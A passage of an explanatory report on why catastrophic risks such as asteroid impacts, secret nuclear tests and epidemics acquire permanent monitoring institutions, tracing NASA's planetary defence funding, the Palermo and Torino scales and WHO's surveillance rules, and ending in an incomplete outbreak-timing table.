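# Why some catastrophic risks acquire permanent monitoring institutions and what AI would need

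## What does it take for risk monitoring to be permanent, and why is it rare?

Risk monitoring is the repeated measurement of a danger in order to notice change and give warning. Three catastrophic risks have organisations that do this every day, although on most days nothing comes of it. On clear nights, survey telescopes photograph the same patches of sky several times, and software picks out moving points of light that might be asteroids heading for Earth. Health ministries and the World Health Organization search clinic reports, laboratory results and news stories for unusual clusters of illness. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna watches for secret nuclear explosions, and its network carries a daily average of about 36 gigabytes of station data and analysis, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

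Few other catastrophic risks have permanent monitoring institutions. Most get a commission, a burst of money after an accident, and then little else. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI), a possible source of catastrophe that changes from month to month, because a single study of it is soon out of date. Whether AI could have such an institution depends partly on why the existing ones survive, since at first sight governments seem unlikely to keep paying for them.

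### Monitoring and its neighbours

If a river sometimes floods a town, an engineer who calculates once how often the water will reach the main street has made an assessment. Reading a gauge every hour, year after year, is monitoring. Monitoring becomes verification when the town uses the gauge to check whether a dam operator upstream is keeping to an agreement about how much water to release. Banning building in the flood plain is regulation, and using boats and sandbags during a flood is emergency response. One organisation may do several of these jobs, but each can fail separately, as when a town has an excellent gauge but no boats.

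The gauge reads a signal, which is something measurable that changes when the risk changes, such as the height of a river, a seismic wave or an unusual number of pneumonia cases. An alert threshold is a level, fixed in advance, at which the measurement triggers a notice or an action.

The line between monitoring and verification is political as well as technical. CTBTO's analysts locate and describe suspicious events. Under the arrangements described in CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, however, member states keep the right to judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion, so any accusation is left to governments.

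### Five tests of permanence

A standing function is work that continues between emergencies and has its own mandate, budget, staff and data supply. Five tests distinguish it from a project that has merely lasted.

1. A legal mandate: a statute, treaty or similar instrument obliges a named organisation, the institutional home, to do the work. Stopping then takes a decision that somebody has to defend.
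2. A recurring budget line: the money comes round every year or two without a fresh argument about whether the work should exist.
3. Dedicated staff: monitoring is their job, and they do not drop it when another department needs them.
4. A guaranteed supply of data: the organisation owns the instruments or has a right to the readings. The goodwill of whoever holds the data does not count.
5. A set route from warning to decision: everyone knows beforehand who receives a warning, how quickly, and who has to answer it.

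Real bodies pass these tests to varying degrees. CTBTO had a budget equivalent to $139.3 million in 2025, with the same amount set for 2026, and 325 staff on fixed-term appointments. But a conference poster by Qorbani estimates that at least a fifth of its data analysts' workload is more than the unit can handle, and they often need two outside helpers. These analysts issued 760,000 reviewed events between June 1999 and 2023, or about 85 a day. CTBTO's warnings reach decision-makers quickly, with automatic event lists sent to states after one, four and six hours and a reviewed bulletin within two days. Its mandate is unusual because the treaty behind it has never entered into force, and the whole operation depends on a preparatory commission.

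### What a warning is worth

A simple formula gives the yearly value of a monitoring system:

V = p × d × a × L − C

Here p is the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year, d is the chance that the system detects it in time, a is the share of the loss that the warning lets people avoid, L is the total loss, and C is the yearly cost of the system.

Suppose a hypothetical catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year and would cause $1 trillion in losses. A monitoring system would detect it in time nine times out of ten, and a timely warning would prevent half the losses. The system's expected benefit would be 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.5 × $1 trillion, or $450 million a year. If the system costs $100 million a year, the net gain would be $350 million a year.

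Because the terms multiply, the benefit is zero if any one of them is zero. If nobody can act on the warning, a is zero and V is minus the cost, however good the instruments are. The formula also helps show where to spend more money. In the example, perfect detection would raise the benefit from $450 million to $500 million, while learning to save all of the loss instead of half would raise it to $900 million. Much of a monitoring body's value therefore depends on things outside it, such as stockpiles, evacuation plans and officials with the authority to use them.

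The formula leaves out two effects that can be large. False alarms impose costs on everyone who responds to them, and a full account would add these to C. When the danger comes from people who want to avoid being caught, monitoring may also lower p by deterring them, a benefit even in years when the instruments record nothing.

### Why governments buy too little of it

Warning is a public good, which means that one country can use it without leaving less for others, and it is hard to exclude anyone. An asteroid forecast is as useful to a country that paid nothing as to the one that built the telescope. Suppose that a hundred countries share the $450 million benefit equally. Each gains $4.5 million a year, so none will pay the $100 million cost alone, even though the total benefit is four and a half times the cost. If one large country stands to bear a quarter of the loss, its share of the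 benefit is $112.5 million. It may then pay the entire cost while the others pay nothing, which leaves the warning system dependent on that country's budget.

Success is also hard to see. In the illustrative case, there is about a 97 per cent chance that thirty years will pass without the catastrophe, so an official could spend a whole career funding monitoring that never detects anything. When the event does come and the warning works, the public sees the modest damage that occurred but not the larger damage that was prevented. The chance that the event falls within any one four-year term is about 0.4 per cent, so a politician who cuts the programme will very probably be out of office before the cut does any visible harm.

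*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) uses American election returns to examine how far voters punish or ignore this kind of foresight. It compares county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004, excluding Alaska, with federal spending on disaster relief and disaster preparedness in the three years before each vote. The statistical model compares each county with itself at other elections and removes effects common to the whole country in a given year. It tests whether counties that received more than their usual share of money gave more than their usual support to the president's party.

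Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the incumbent party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Raising relief from $1 to $10 a head gained the party about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Federal spending followed the same pattern, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004, in 2008 prices.

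Yet preparedness spending was much better value. Counties that had received more of it in the previous two election cycles suffered less damage in the current one, and each dollar avoided an estimated $7.37 of damage within a single cycle. Healy and Malhotra put the total at about $15 when later years are included, allowing for interest and the wearing out of flood works, so about half of the benefit arrives after the first cycle. These are averages over projects already chosen, presumably the most urgent ones, and the next dollar would do less. They are also imprecise. The reported standard error implies a range of very roughly $1.60 to $13 around the first figure, though even the low end exceeds the dollar spent. The money went mostly to flood control, training and similar measures, so the study applies to monitoring only by analogy, but the analogy is close because both are collective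 protection paid for in advance.

The study's tests gave little support to the usual explanation, that elections are too frequent. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when they began and finished within one presidential term, and money spent in the year before the vote had little more effect than money spread over three years. The public-good explanation did better, since relief won votes only when it reached individuals as direct payments, not when it served common purposes such as clearing debris. The tests leave open whether politicians themselves discount benefits that will fall to their successors.

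It also leaves open whether voters dislike preparedness or just never hear of it. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69 per cent would put prevention ahead of relief and 20 per cent the reverse. The preference held after respondents read opposing arguments, and Republicans and people with little trust in government shared it. Ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters learn about relief because it follows a newsworthy disaster, whereas prevention spending goes unreported. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators Do Not Harness Voter Support for Disaster Preparedness*, blame politicians, because the public in their study cared as much about preparedness as about relief and lawmakers did not make use of that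 support.

People can endorse prevention in a survey without giving anything up, while election results reflect only what voters noticed. The two sets of findings are consistent if people approve of prevention but cannot tell who funded it. Project Impact, a deliberately public scheme run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency in the late 1990s, offers a small piece of evidence for this. It gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters. Healy and Malhotra found that the Democrats, then in the White House, did 1.9 points better in participating counties than elsewhere between 1996 and 2000, though they could not rule out other causes. The next administration cancelled the scheme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle whose damage it had helped to limit. It is harder to win votes with monitoring than with projects like these, because monitoring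 produces nothing as visible as a new levee.

### How a neglected risk reaches the agenda

If the incentives are this poor, any permanent monitoring needs explaining. The standard starting point is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) by the political scientist John Kingdon, which draws on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. It describes three streams that run through government more or less independently. The problem stream consists of conditions competing for recognition as problems government ought to fix. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists develop and keep ready, often for years. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. The three occasionally come together in a short-lived "policy window", usually with help from a "policy entrepreneur", who has been waiting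 with a solution and attaches it to a current problem.

Kingdon noticed that statistics tracking a problem often need a push from outside before anybody in government attends to them. This is a difficulty for monitoring, which produces such statistics. In January 2005, for example, experts were already calling flood risk in California's Central Valley a time bomb, but their warnings produced no large-scale action. Hurricane Katrina flooded much of New Orleans that August. The measurements of California's levees had not changed by the next year, when, as Healy and Malhotra recount, 64 per cent of the state's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. Support was 67 per cent in Los Angeles County, which most of the work would not directly protect.

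Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for an event that helps push a problem onto the government's agenda. Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, defined the term more narrowly. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of it, affects a definable place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. Birkland called it "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, whereas school shootings repeatedly draw attention but seldom change the law.

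Slow disasters fit the definition badly. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) argue in *During Disaster* that even COVID-19 doesn't meet it, since the pandemic did not surprise experts and had no single location. It dominated the agenda anyway, but at the time of their study it had produced little learning that could be applied to similar hazards. A danger that builds gradually may never cause the single shocking event that reformers rely on.

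In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) revised his earlier theory, which he judged too mechanical. He argues that shocking events can break deadlocks or speed up changes already under way, but do not guarantee new policy. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, stresses that getting an issue onto the agenda and getting a policy adopted are separate hurdles. In one refinement of Kingdon's theory that Signé reviews, a policy window produces only a commitment to do something, which must then survive bargaining among people with vetoes. Permanent monitoring also needs funding that continues after the window has closed.

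Living through a disaster does not sustain public support for preparedness. *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (Bechtel and Mannino, 2021), a survey of 2,618 Americans, found that people who had experienced a disaster were no more willing than others to pay for preparedness, although information about how well it works did make them more willing. In New Orleans, concern about flooding faded quickly after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. In late 2006, 30 per cent of residents placed the repair of levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, according to Healy and Malhotra, 2 per cent of voters named flood and hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions differ somewhat, but hardly enough to explain the fall. The federal government had expanded its work on the city's levees after an earlier hurricane, Betsy, in 1965. That work was due to finish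 in 1978, but the date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so it was still incomplete when Katrina struck.

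## How did asteroid detection become a funded programme?

Concern about flooding faded quickly even in New Orleans. Nobody alive has lived through a catastrophic asteroid impact, and no recorded impact has destroyed a city. Yet NASA funds planetary defence, the work of finding dangerous asteroids and comets, predicting their paths and learning to deflect them. This work received $3.3 million in 2008. In 2024 its budget was $296.7 million, according to NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025).

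### The goals

The scientific case dates from 1980. The physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel measured iridium in sediments laid down when the dinosaurs died out. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. They found about 30 times the background level in Italy, 160 times in Denmark and 20 times in New Zealand, and inferred that an asteroid roughly 10 km across had thrown up enough dust to darken the planet. Many geologists doubted the impact until about a decade later, when researchers identified a buried crater of the right age at Chicxulub in Mexico.

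In March 1989, an asteroid a few hundred metres wide, now called Asclepius, passed Earth at less than twice the Moon's distance, and astronomers found it only after it had gone by. The near miss put more pressure on legislators than an extinction 66 million years ago, and the next year Congress asked NASA to study how to find such objects. The Spaceguard report of 1992, named after a warning system in an Arthur C. Clarke novel, proposed six telescopes around the world. Over 25 years, they would find at least 90 per cent of near-Earth objects more than 1 km across, the size at which an impact could ruin harvests worldwide. The network was expected to cost roughly $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, but it was never built.

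In July 1994, about twenty fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark scars that amateurs could see through small telescopes. The impacts had most of the features of a focusing event, except that the damage was on another planet. The House of Representatives called for a survey of objects over 1 km that year, and in 1998 NASA committed to finding 90 per cent of them within ten years. It met that goal about three years late. In 2011 NASA astronomers estimated that they had found 911 of about 981 such asteroids, or 93 per cent. The search cost $3 million to $5 million a year and relied mostly on existing telescopes fitted with modern electronic detectors.

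Congress had already set a harder goal in the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act of 2005, which told NASA to find 90 per cent of objects at least 140 metres across by 2020 and added asteroid warning to the agency's statutory purposes. Asteroids of about this size are too small to end civilisation but could devastate a region. Asteroid 2020 LD, between 50 and 200 metres wide, passed inside the Moon's orbit in June 2020, and astronomers again noticed it only afterwards. NASA's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), put the energy of an impact at 200 megatons of TNT, enough to level buildings more than 20 km away.

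NASA missed the 2020 deadline by a wide margin. According to NASA OIG's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), it had found 24 per cent of these objects by September 2014 and about 45 per cent by April 2025. Dreier (2019), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, gives a figure of 40 per cent for January 2019. Taken at face value, these numbers mean that progress slowed from nearly four percentage points a year to less than one, and at the slower pace the surveys would need another half-century to reach 90 per cent. The comparison is rough because astronomers extrapolate the total from counts in part of the sky and occasionally revise it, but it suggests that ground-based telescopes have already found the asteroids that are easiest to detect.

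### A mandate without money

Congress set the 2005 goal without providing funds to meet it. For the next five years, according to Dreier, the survey received less than $4 million a year, about 0.02 per cent of NASA's spending and less than the travel budget for headquarters staff. Of the five tests of permanence, the programme clearly passed only the legal one.

The programme was also understaffed. When NASA's Office of Inspector General audited it in 2014, a single executive was managing a loose collection of research projects, and NASA had no official procedure for telling the rest of the government about a likely impact. The auditors recommended a formal programme, and NASA officials used that recommendation to justify creating the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016. The 2005 Act therefore had a delayed effect, because it gave the auditors a numerical target to judge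 the agency against.

Funding had begun before the new office opened. The table shows some of the budgets, in millions of dollars, that Casey Dreier compiled. Dreier leads space policy at the Planetary Society, an American group that campaigns for space exploration. American fiscal years begin in October of the previous calendar year. DART is the Double Asteroid Redirection Test, a spacecraft that NASA crashed into an asteroid in 2022 to change its orbit.

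| Fiscal year | White House request | Actual budget | Of which DART | Of which observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | – | 3.7 |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | – | 7.8 |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | – | 20.4 |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | – | 40.5 |
| 2015 | 40.0 | 40.0 | – | 40.0 |
| 2016 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 6.4 | 43.6 |
| 2017 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 16.1 | 43.9 |
| 2018 | 50.0 | 76.0 | 41.0 | 35.0 |
| 2019 | 150.0 | 157.0 | 98.0 | 59.0 |

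Total funding grew by more than 4,000 per cent between 2009 and 2019. Dreier looks for a political cause because the arguments for searching had not changed since 2005. The first big increase, in the budget request for 2011, followed a review that called NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon unsustainable and suggested an asteroid as one alternative destination. NASA justified the extra money partly by saying that the survey would find asteroids for astronauts to visit. The request doubled again for 2014, when NASA was proposing to tow a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon and needed to find a suitable one.

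The White House asked for a smaller rise, to $50 million, for 2016. The increases in 2017 and 2018 came from Congress, which funded DART before NASA had formally proposed the mission. Over the two years, Congress provided $36 million more for planetary defence than the White House had requested. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which managed DART, was finishing another spacecraft at the time and, as Dreier notes, had no other planetary mission of its own lined up.

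The Chelyabinsk explosion is the obvious rival explanation for the programme's funding, because the budget for asteroid observations doubled the following year. On 15 February 2013, an asteroid 18 metres wide exploded about 23 km above the Russian city with the force of 30 atomic bombs, damaging buildings and injuring more than 1,000 people. Nobody had detected it beforehand because it approached from the direction of the Sun.

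Funding for asteroid detection had already jumped to about $20 million a year before the Chelyabinsk explosion, so the explosion can't have caused that increase. Dreier reports that the White House had also settled its 2014 request by the time the asteroid struck. The 2015 request was the first drawn up entirely after Chelyabinsk, and it was half a million dollars lower. The 2016 request rose by $10 million, but most of the increase went to DART. Chelyabinsk may have made Congress readier to approve the 2014 request in full, which it had not done in 2011. But Congress had also approved the 2012 and 2013 requests in full, without an explosion to prompt it.

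Dreier's explanation rests mainly on timing and the wording of budget documents, and two or three funding jumps are few to generalise from. The case for asteroid searches was also better prepared than before, because the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, had published a report in early 2010 on what a larger budget could achieve. That fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, in which a prepared proposal is adopted when it can be attached to somebody else's problem. NASA later abandoned the plan to send astronauts to an asteroid, which had been the argument for the larger observation budget, but the budget stayed at around $40 million.

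DART accounted for nearly two thirds of the budget increase between 2009 and 2019, so most of the growth did not pay for monitoring. In 2018 the observations budget fell even though the total rose. NASA OIG puts the observations programme's budget at $41 million in 2025, almost the same as in 2014. American consumer prices rose by more than a third over that period, so the money bought about a quarter less.

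### From a point of light to an impact probability

The observations programme pays for survey telescopes in Arizona, Hawaii and elsewhere. When software finds a moving point in successive images, the observatory sends the point's positions and times to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which collects measurements from around the world. The centre calculates a preliminary orbit, checks whether the object is new and publishes the data so that other astronomers can make follow-up observations. NASA's Center for Near Earth Object Studies in California then computes a more precise orbit. One of its programs, Scout, checks newly reported objects for an imminent impact, and another, Sentry, checks confirmed objects for possible impacts over the next hundred years.

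A few nights of observations of an asteroid fit many slightly different orbits. Suppose these orbits put the asteroid somewhere along a line 1.3 million km long on the day it passes Earth, and Earth lies on that line. Earth is about 13,000 km wide, so if every position is equally likely, the chance of a collision is 1 per cent. More observations then shorten the line to 430,000 km. If Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3 per cent, although nothing about the asteroid has changed. Later observations usually shorten the line until Earth is no longer on it, and the chance drops to zero.

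A survey telescope discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 in late December 2024, and Sentry calculated that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The probability of impact passed 1 per cent in January 2025 and reached 3.1 per cent on 18 February, according to The Space Review's *An asteroid’s threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025). Further observations reduced it to almost zero within days.

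A 3 per cent chance sounds alarming, but its importance depends on the asteroid's size and on how often similar objects hit Earth anyway. Specialists use the Palermo scale to compare the two:

PS = log₁₀ [ P ÷ (f × T) ], where f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

P is the probability of the impact, T is the number of years until it would happen, and E is its energy in megatons of TNT. The background frequency, f, is the expected number of impacts per year with at least that much energy. A value of 0 means the asteroid is as threatening as all others of its size or larger, known and unknown, combined over the same period. At +1 it is ten times as threatening, and at −2 it is a hundredth as threatening. Astronomers consider values between −2 and 0 worth careful monitoring and positive values a reason for concern.

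When 2024 YR4's impact probability, P, peaked at 0.031, the time until the possible impact, T, was 7.84 years. Its energy has to be estimated from its size, which astronomers put at between 40 and 90 metres. A rocky asteroid 55 metres wide, with a density of 2,600 kg per cubic metre and a speed of 17 km per second, would carry about 7.8 megatons of energy. The background frequency, f, is then 0.03 × 7.8^(−0.8), or 0.0058 a year, which is about one such impact every 170 years. Over 7.84 years, the background chance is 0.045. Dividing 0.031 by 0.045 gives 0.68, and the logarithm of that is −0.17. At its peak, the asteroid therefore posed about two thirds of the background risk for impacts of that energy.

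The score depends heavily on size, because energy grows with the cube of the diameter. With the same density and speed, an asteroid 40 metres wide would have carried 3 megatons and scored −0.50. At 90 metres it would have carried 34 megatons and scored +0.35, more than twice the background risk. The published range of sizes therefore included both scores that merit careful monitoring and scores that merit concern, and determining which applied required better measurements of both the asteroid and its orbit.

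The Torino scale is meant for the public. It rates possible impacts in whole numbers from 0 to 10, based on their probability and energy. Levels 8, 9 and 10 are certain collisions with local, regional and global effects respectively. 2024 YR4 reached level 3, which means at least a 1 per cent chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. Only Apophis, a much larger asteroid, has ranked higher. It briefly stood at level 4 in December 2004, although its peak probability was slightly lower than 2024 YR4's, before further observations ruled out that impact.

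### Who gets the warning

NASA adopted its notification policy in January 2017. If an object more than 10 metres across has at least a 1 per cent chance of hitting Earth, the Planetary Defense Coordination Office prepares a message, and senior NASA officials send it to the White House, Congress and other departments. NASA also coordinates the International Asteroid Warning Network, through which it notifies the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs. The network had more than 70 signatories from about 30 countries in May 2025, including space agencies, universities and individual astronomers. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, a forum of national space agencies, considers whether a spacecraft could deflect the object and recommends what to do. Governments would have to decide on a mission and pay for it.

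2024 YR4 triggered this procedure for the first time. Kelly Fast, NASA's acting planetary defence officer, told a National Academies committee that everything the office had prepared for "started happening". Nicola Fox, NASA's head of science, told Congress that the exercise had resolved some of the minor problems. One difficulty was that the warning came in the first weeks of a new administration. The Space Review reports that NASA's acting administrator chaired a meeting of officials from other agencies who were new to their jobs and needed someone to explain what was going on.

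A threshold of 1 per cent also means that most notifications will concern asteroids that miss. This is tolerable because astronomers initially respond just by pointing more telescopes at the object. It would be much less tolerable if each notice set off an evacuation. Explaining the numbers to the public is harder. While the impact probability was still climbing, some people online wondered whether it was time to act, although such a rise often comes shortly before an all-clear.

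### Staff, telescopes and budgets since 2025

The first real test of the warning procedure had gone reasonably well, but NASA OIG found the office behind it badly understaffed. In May 2025 the office had one full-time civil servant, the same number as the programme had in 2014. A contractor helped, and part-time staff added the equivalent of about three full-time posts. This group had to oversee a strategy with 8 goals and 42 action items, and officials in some other NASA offices did not know who was responsible for their share.

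NASA had already identified the problem twice. Its policy office drafted a critical assessment in July 2023 but never released it, because the office expected resistance from senior managers. NASA announced the office's closure in March 2025. The planetary defence staff wrote their own reorganisation plan in September 2023, but NASA had not acted on it by January 2025. NASA OIG attributes part of the trouble to the programme's place in the science directorate, which exists mainly to make discoveries and where a search for hazards has to compete with missions such as Mars rovers. After the audit, NASA management accepted, fully or in part, all six recommendations, which included a better management structure and a long-term plan.

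NASA's best chance of meeting the 2005 goal is NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope. Dark asteroids reflect little sunlight but glow in the infrared as the Sun warms them. From space, the telescope can also search nearer the Sun, where glare prevents ground-based telescopes from observing. NASA expects it to find two thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids over 140 metres within 5 years and 90 per cent within 10 to 12. If it launches in 2028, it would reach 90 per cent 18 to 20 years after the 2020 deadline.

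Part of the delay came from trying to save money. NASA estimated that the project needed $174.2 million in 2023 but provided $90 million. According to NASA OIG, replanning around such shortages moved the launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised the expected cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. NASA (2026) announced in October that the sunshade, the spacecraft's largest component, was ready. The launch deadline is June 2028, though in 2025 managers hoped to be ready as early as autumn 2027.

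The director of the Minor Planet Center told Congress that NEO Surveyor and the new Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile would together supply ten times as much data on near-Earth objects as all other current sources combined. These discoveries will create more work for other telescopes on the ground, which will have to make many of the follow-up observations that determine the orbits. Officials at two existing observatories told the auditors that overdue maintenance was already affecting their work, and one observatory needed to replace two old cameras.

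The NEO Surveyor telescope has so far escaped the White House's deepest proposed cuts to NASA. For 2026 the White House requested $266.3 million for the telescope while seeking to nearly halve the agency's science budget. In January 2026 Congress rejected most of the cuts and gave the telescope $300 million (Kiraly, 2026, *You just saved NASA's budget*). For 2027 the White House proposed cutting science by 46 per cent and again spared the telescope. Dreier (2026) notes in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* that it also spared two unrelated missions, Dragonfly and the Roman Space Telescope, both close to launch. Concern about asteroids may therefore have had little to do with the decision to spare NEO Surveyor.

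Funding for missions to Apophis follows the same pattern. Apophis, an asteroid about 335 metres wide, will pass within 32,000 km of Earth in April 2029 without hitting it, close enough to see with the naked eye. The OSIRIS-APEX spacecraft is already in space and could reach it two months later to study how Earth's gravity has changed it. The White House proposed cancelling the mission for 2026, but Congress gave it $20 million. The House committee that drafts NASA's budget wants the mission to continue in 2027 despite another proposal to cancel it, according to isstracker.pl's *House appropriators approve spending bill that keeps NASA budget flat*. The European Space Agency has also put money into Ramses, a mission meant to arrive before the flyby.

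As of mid-November 2026, neither chamber of Congress had passed its bill for NASA's 2027 budget. The House committee had approved at least $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor (*House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*), and a Senate proposal would slightly increase NASA's science budget (Smith, 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*). Even an enacted budget does not guarantee that work will continue. In February 2026, NASA headquarters ordered a pause on 17 science missions, many of which Congress had explicitly supported, according to the American Astronomical Society (AAS, 2026).

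A lack of public support does not explain planetary defence's funding problems. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60 per cent of Americans said that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, compared with 12 per cent for sending people to the Moon. Jared Isaacman, now NASA's administrator, wrote in February 2025 that planetary defence seemed "disproportionately underfunded". Yet the budget plan that NASA published in May 2025 showed planetary defence funding falling from $346.3 million in 2027 to $81.0 million in 2028.

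Most of that drop comes from the end of NEO Surveyor's construction. In 2028 NASA would spend $37.1 million on NEO Surveyor and $44.0 million on the rest of the programme. The latter is slightly more than now, so telescope observations would continue. But the plan includes no new spacecraft, and NASA OIG warns that NEO Surveyor could be the programme's last mission for the foreseeable future. If Dreier is right about where the money came from, the lack of a new mission also matters for the observations, because once NEO Surveyor is built, fewer laboratories, contractors and members of Congress will have a direct stake in the budget that also pays for the telescopes.

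## How did disease surveillance become permanent, and why does its funding rise and fall?

Much of the money for planetary defence came from people who wanted to build spacecraft, and international disease reporting similarly began with people interested in trade. In the early nineteenth century, Mediterranean ports held ships in quarantine for weeks to keep out plague and cholera. Each port had its own rules, and merchants bore the cost. In July 1851 twelve governments each sent a doctor and a diplomat to Paris to agree on common rules. The conference lasted six months and changed little, partly because doctors still disagreed about how cholera spread.

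Governments did not bring a lasting convention into effect until 1892, and it covered only ships using the Suez Canal. The Dresden convention of 1893 required them to report cholera outbreaks to one another. A permanent office in Paris began collecting reports in 1909, and from 1925 a League of Nations bureau in Singapore issued weekly bulletins on epidemics in Asian ports. The World Health Organization (WHO) took over this work when it opened in 1948. In 1951 its members merged the old conventions into one set of rules, which they renamed the International Health Regulations in 1969.

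These rules covered a short list of diseases, which by 1981 had shrunk to cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO also depended on governments for its information, and they often withheld it. In 1995 WHO's members asked for a revision, but drafting went slowly until severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in southern China in November 2002. China did not tell WHO about it until 11 February 2003. The old rules did not require China to report it at all, because SARS was a new disease and not on the list. The epidemic infected about 8,000 people and killed 774. WHO's members adopted the rewritten Regulations in May 2005, which took effect two years later. Kingdon's theory fits this sequence well, since specialists had been working on the revision for years before an epidemic made it urgent.

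### A customer every season

WHO's influenza network is older than the Regulations and has been more stable. In 1947 an American vaccine that had protected soldiers a few years earlier failed because the virus had changed. Vaccine makers needed to know which strains were circulating, and no country could learn this from its own patients alone. WHO's founders set up a World Influenza Centre in London, and in 1952 WHO started a worldwide network of laboratories, now called the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System.

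About 150 national laboratories test samples from patients with flu-like illness and send a selection of viruses to a few collaborating centres, including those in London, Melbourne and Tokyo. Scientists there infect ferrets with known strains and check whether the animals' antibodies still block the new viruses. They also compare genetic sequences. If antibodies to last year's vaccine strain work poorly against a spreading virus, the vaccine probably needs changing. WHO's advisers choose strains in February for the northern winter and in September for the southern one, because manufacturers need about six months to make the doses.

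Vaccine makers need new measurements from the network every season. If it stopped, they would soon be guessing what to put in their vaccines, and doctors might see the results the following winter. By contrast, a pause in the search for asteroids would probably have no visible effect for decades. Taking part in the network also gives laboratories test materials, training and a check on their own results.

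The same samples can reveal a new type of influenza capable of causing a pandemic, so a routine service supports the watch for a catastrophe. In the formula for the value of monitoring, this adds a term S for the yearly value of the routine service:

V = p × d × a × L + S − C

If S is larger than C, the system is worth its cost even in a year when the chance of catastrophe is zero. WHO put the network's running costs at $56.5 million for 2010, which is small compared with the value of the vaccines that depend on it. But S justifies surveillance only for influenza. No manufacturer needed yearly data on the viruses that cause SARS, Ebola or COVID-19, and surveillance for those diseases has depended on the Regulations and on project funding.

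### What the 2005 Regulations require

The rewritten Regulations have no closed list. They apply to any event that could endanger health in other countries, including chemical and radiation accidents. National officials must assess an urgent report within 48 hours. Four diseases always require notification: smallpox, polio from wild virus, SARS and human influenza of a new subtype. For other events, officials answer the four questions in Annex 2:

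1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. The threshold is low, as 11 of the 16 possible combinations of answers lead to notification, and no question depends on a diagnosis. In early May 2026, for example, an unknown illness killed four health workers within four days in Mongbwalu, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. The event was serious and unusual, so two answers were yes. WHO received an alert on 5 May, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa (2026), ten days before a laboratory in Kinshasa identified the cause as Bundibugyo virus, a rare form of Ebola.

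The 24 hours start at the assessment, however, not at the first case, so a government that has poor laboratories or avoids looking can let an outbreak spread for months without missing the deadline.

To reduce this dependence on governments, the Regulations let WHO use unofficial reports. WHO must ask the government concerned to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to give an initial reply. If the government refuses WHO's help and the risk is great enough, WHO may share what it knows with other countries.

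Many unofficial reports come through ProMED, an email service that began in 1994. Its moderators, specialists in human, animal and plant disease, check and comment on news from doctors and local media. On 10 February 2003 it published a question about rumoured deaths in the Chinese city of Guangzhou, a day before China reported SARS to WHO. Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) has searched news stories in several languages since 1997. WHO's platform, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, has combined such feeds since 2017.

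WHO's director-general can then declare a public health emergency of international concern if the event is extraordinary, puts other countries at risk through international spread, and potentially requires a coordinated international response. A committee of outside experts normally advises the director-general first. WHO issues recommendations with the declaration but can't compel anyone to follow them.

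The 2026 Ebola outbreak shows how officials apply the criteria. On 17 May the Democratic Republic of the Congo had eight laboratory-confirmed cases and 246 suspected ones. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) explains why so few confirmed cases were enough to declare an emergency. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that many infected people had not yet been tested, and two travellers with no apparent link to each other had fallen ill in Uganda. Reuters' *Ebola likely circulating in Congo for 2 months* (2026) reports that the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, was the first WHO chief to declare an emergency without first consulting the committee. The committee agreed with him two days later.

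### Three outbreaks, timed

| | Ebola in West Africa | COVID-19 | Ebola in Congo |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known infections | December 2013 | Early December 2019 | February 2026 |
| Outbreak recognised | 22 March 2014 | 31 December 2019 | 15 May 2026 |
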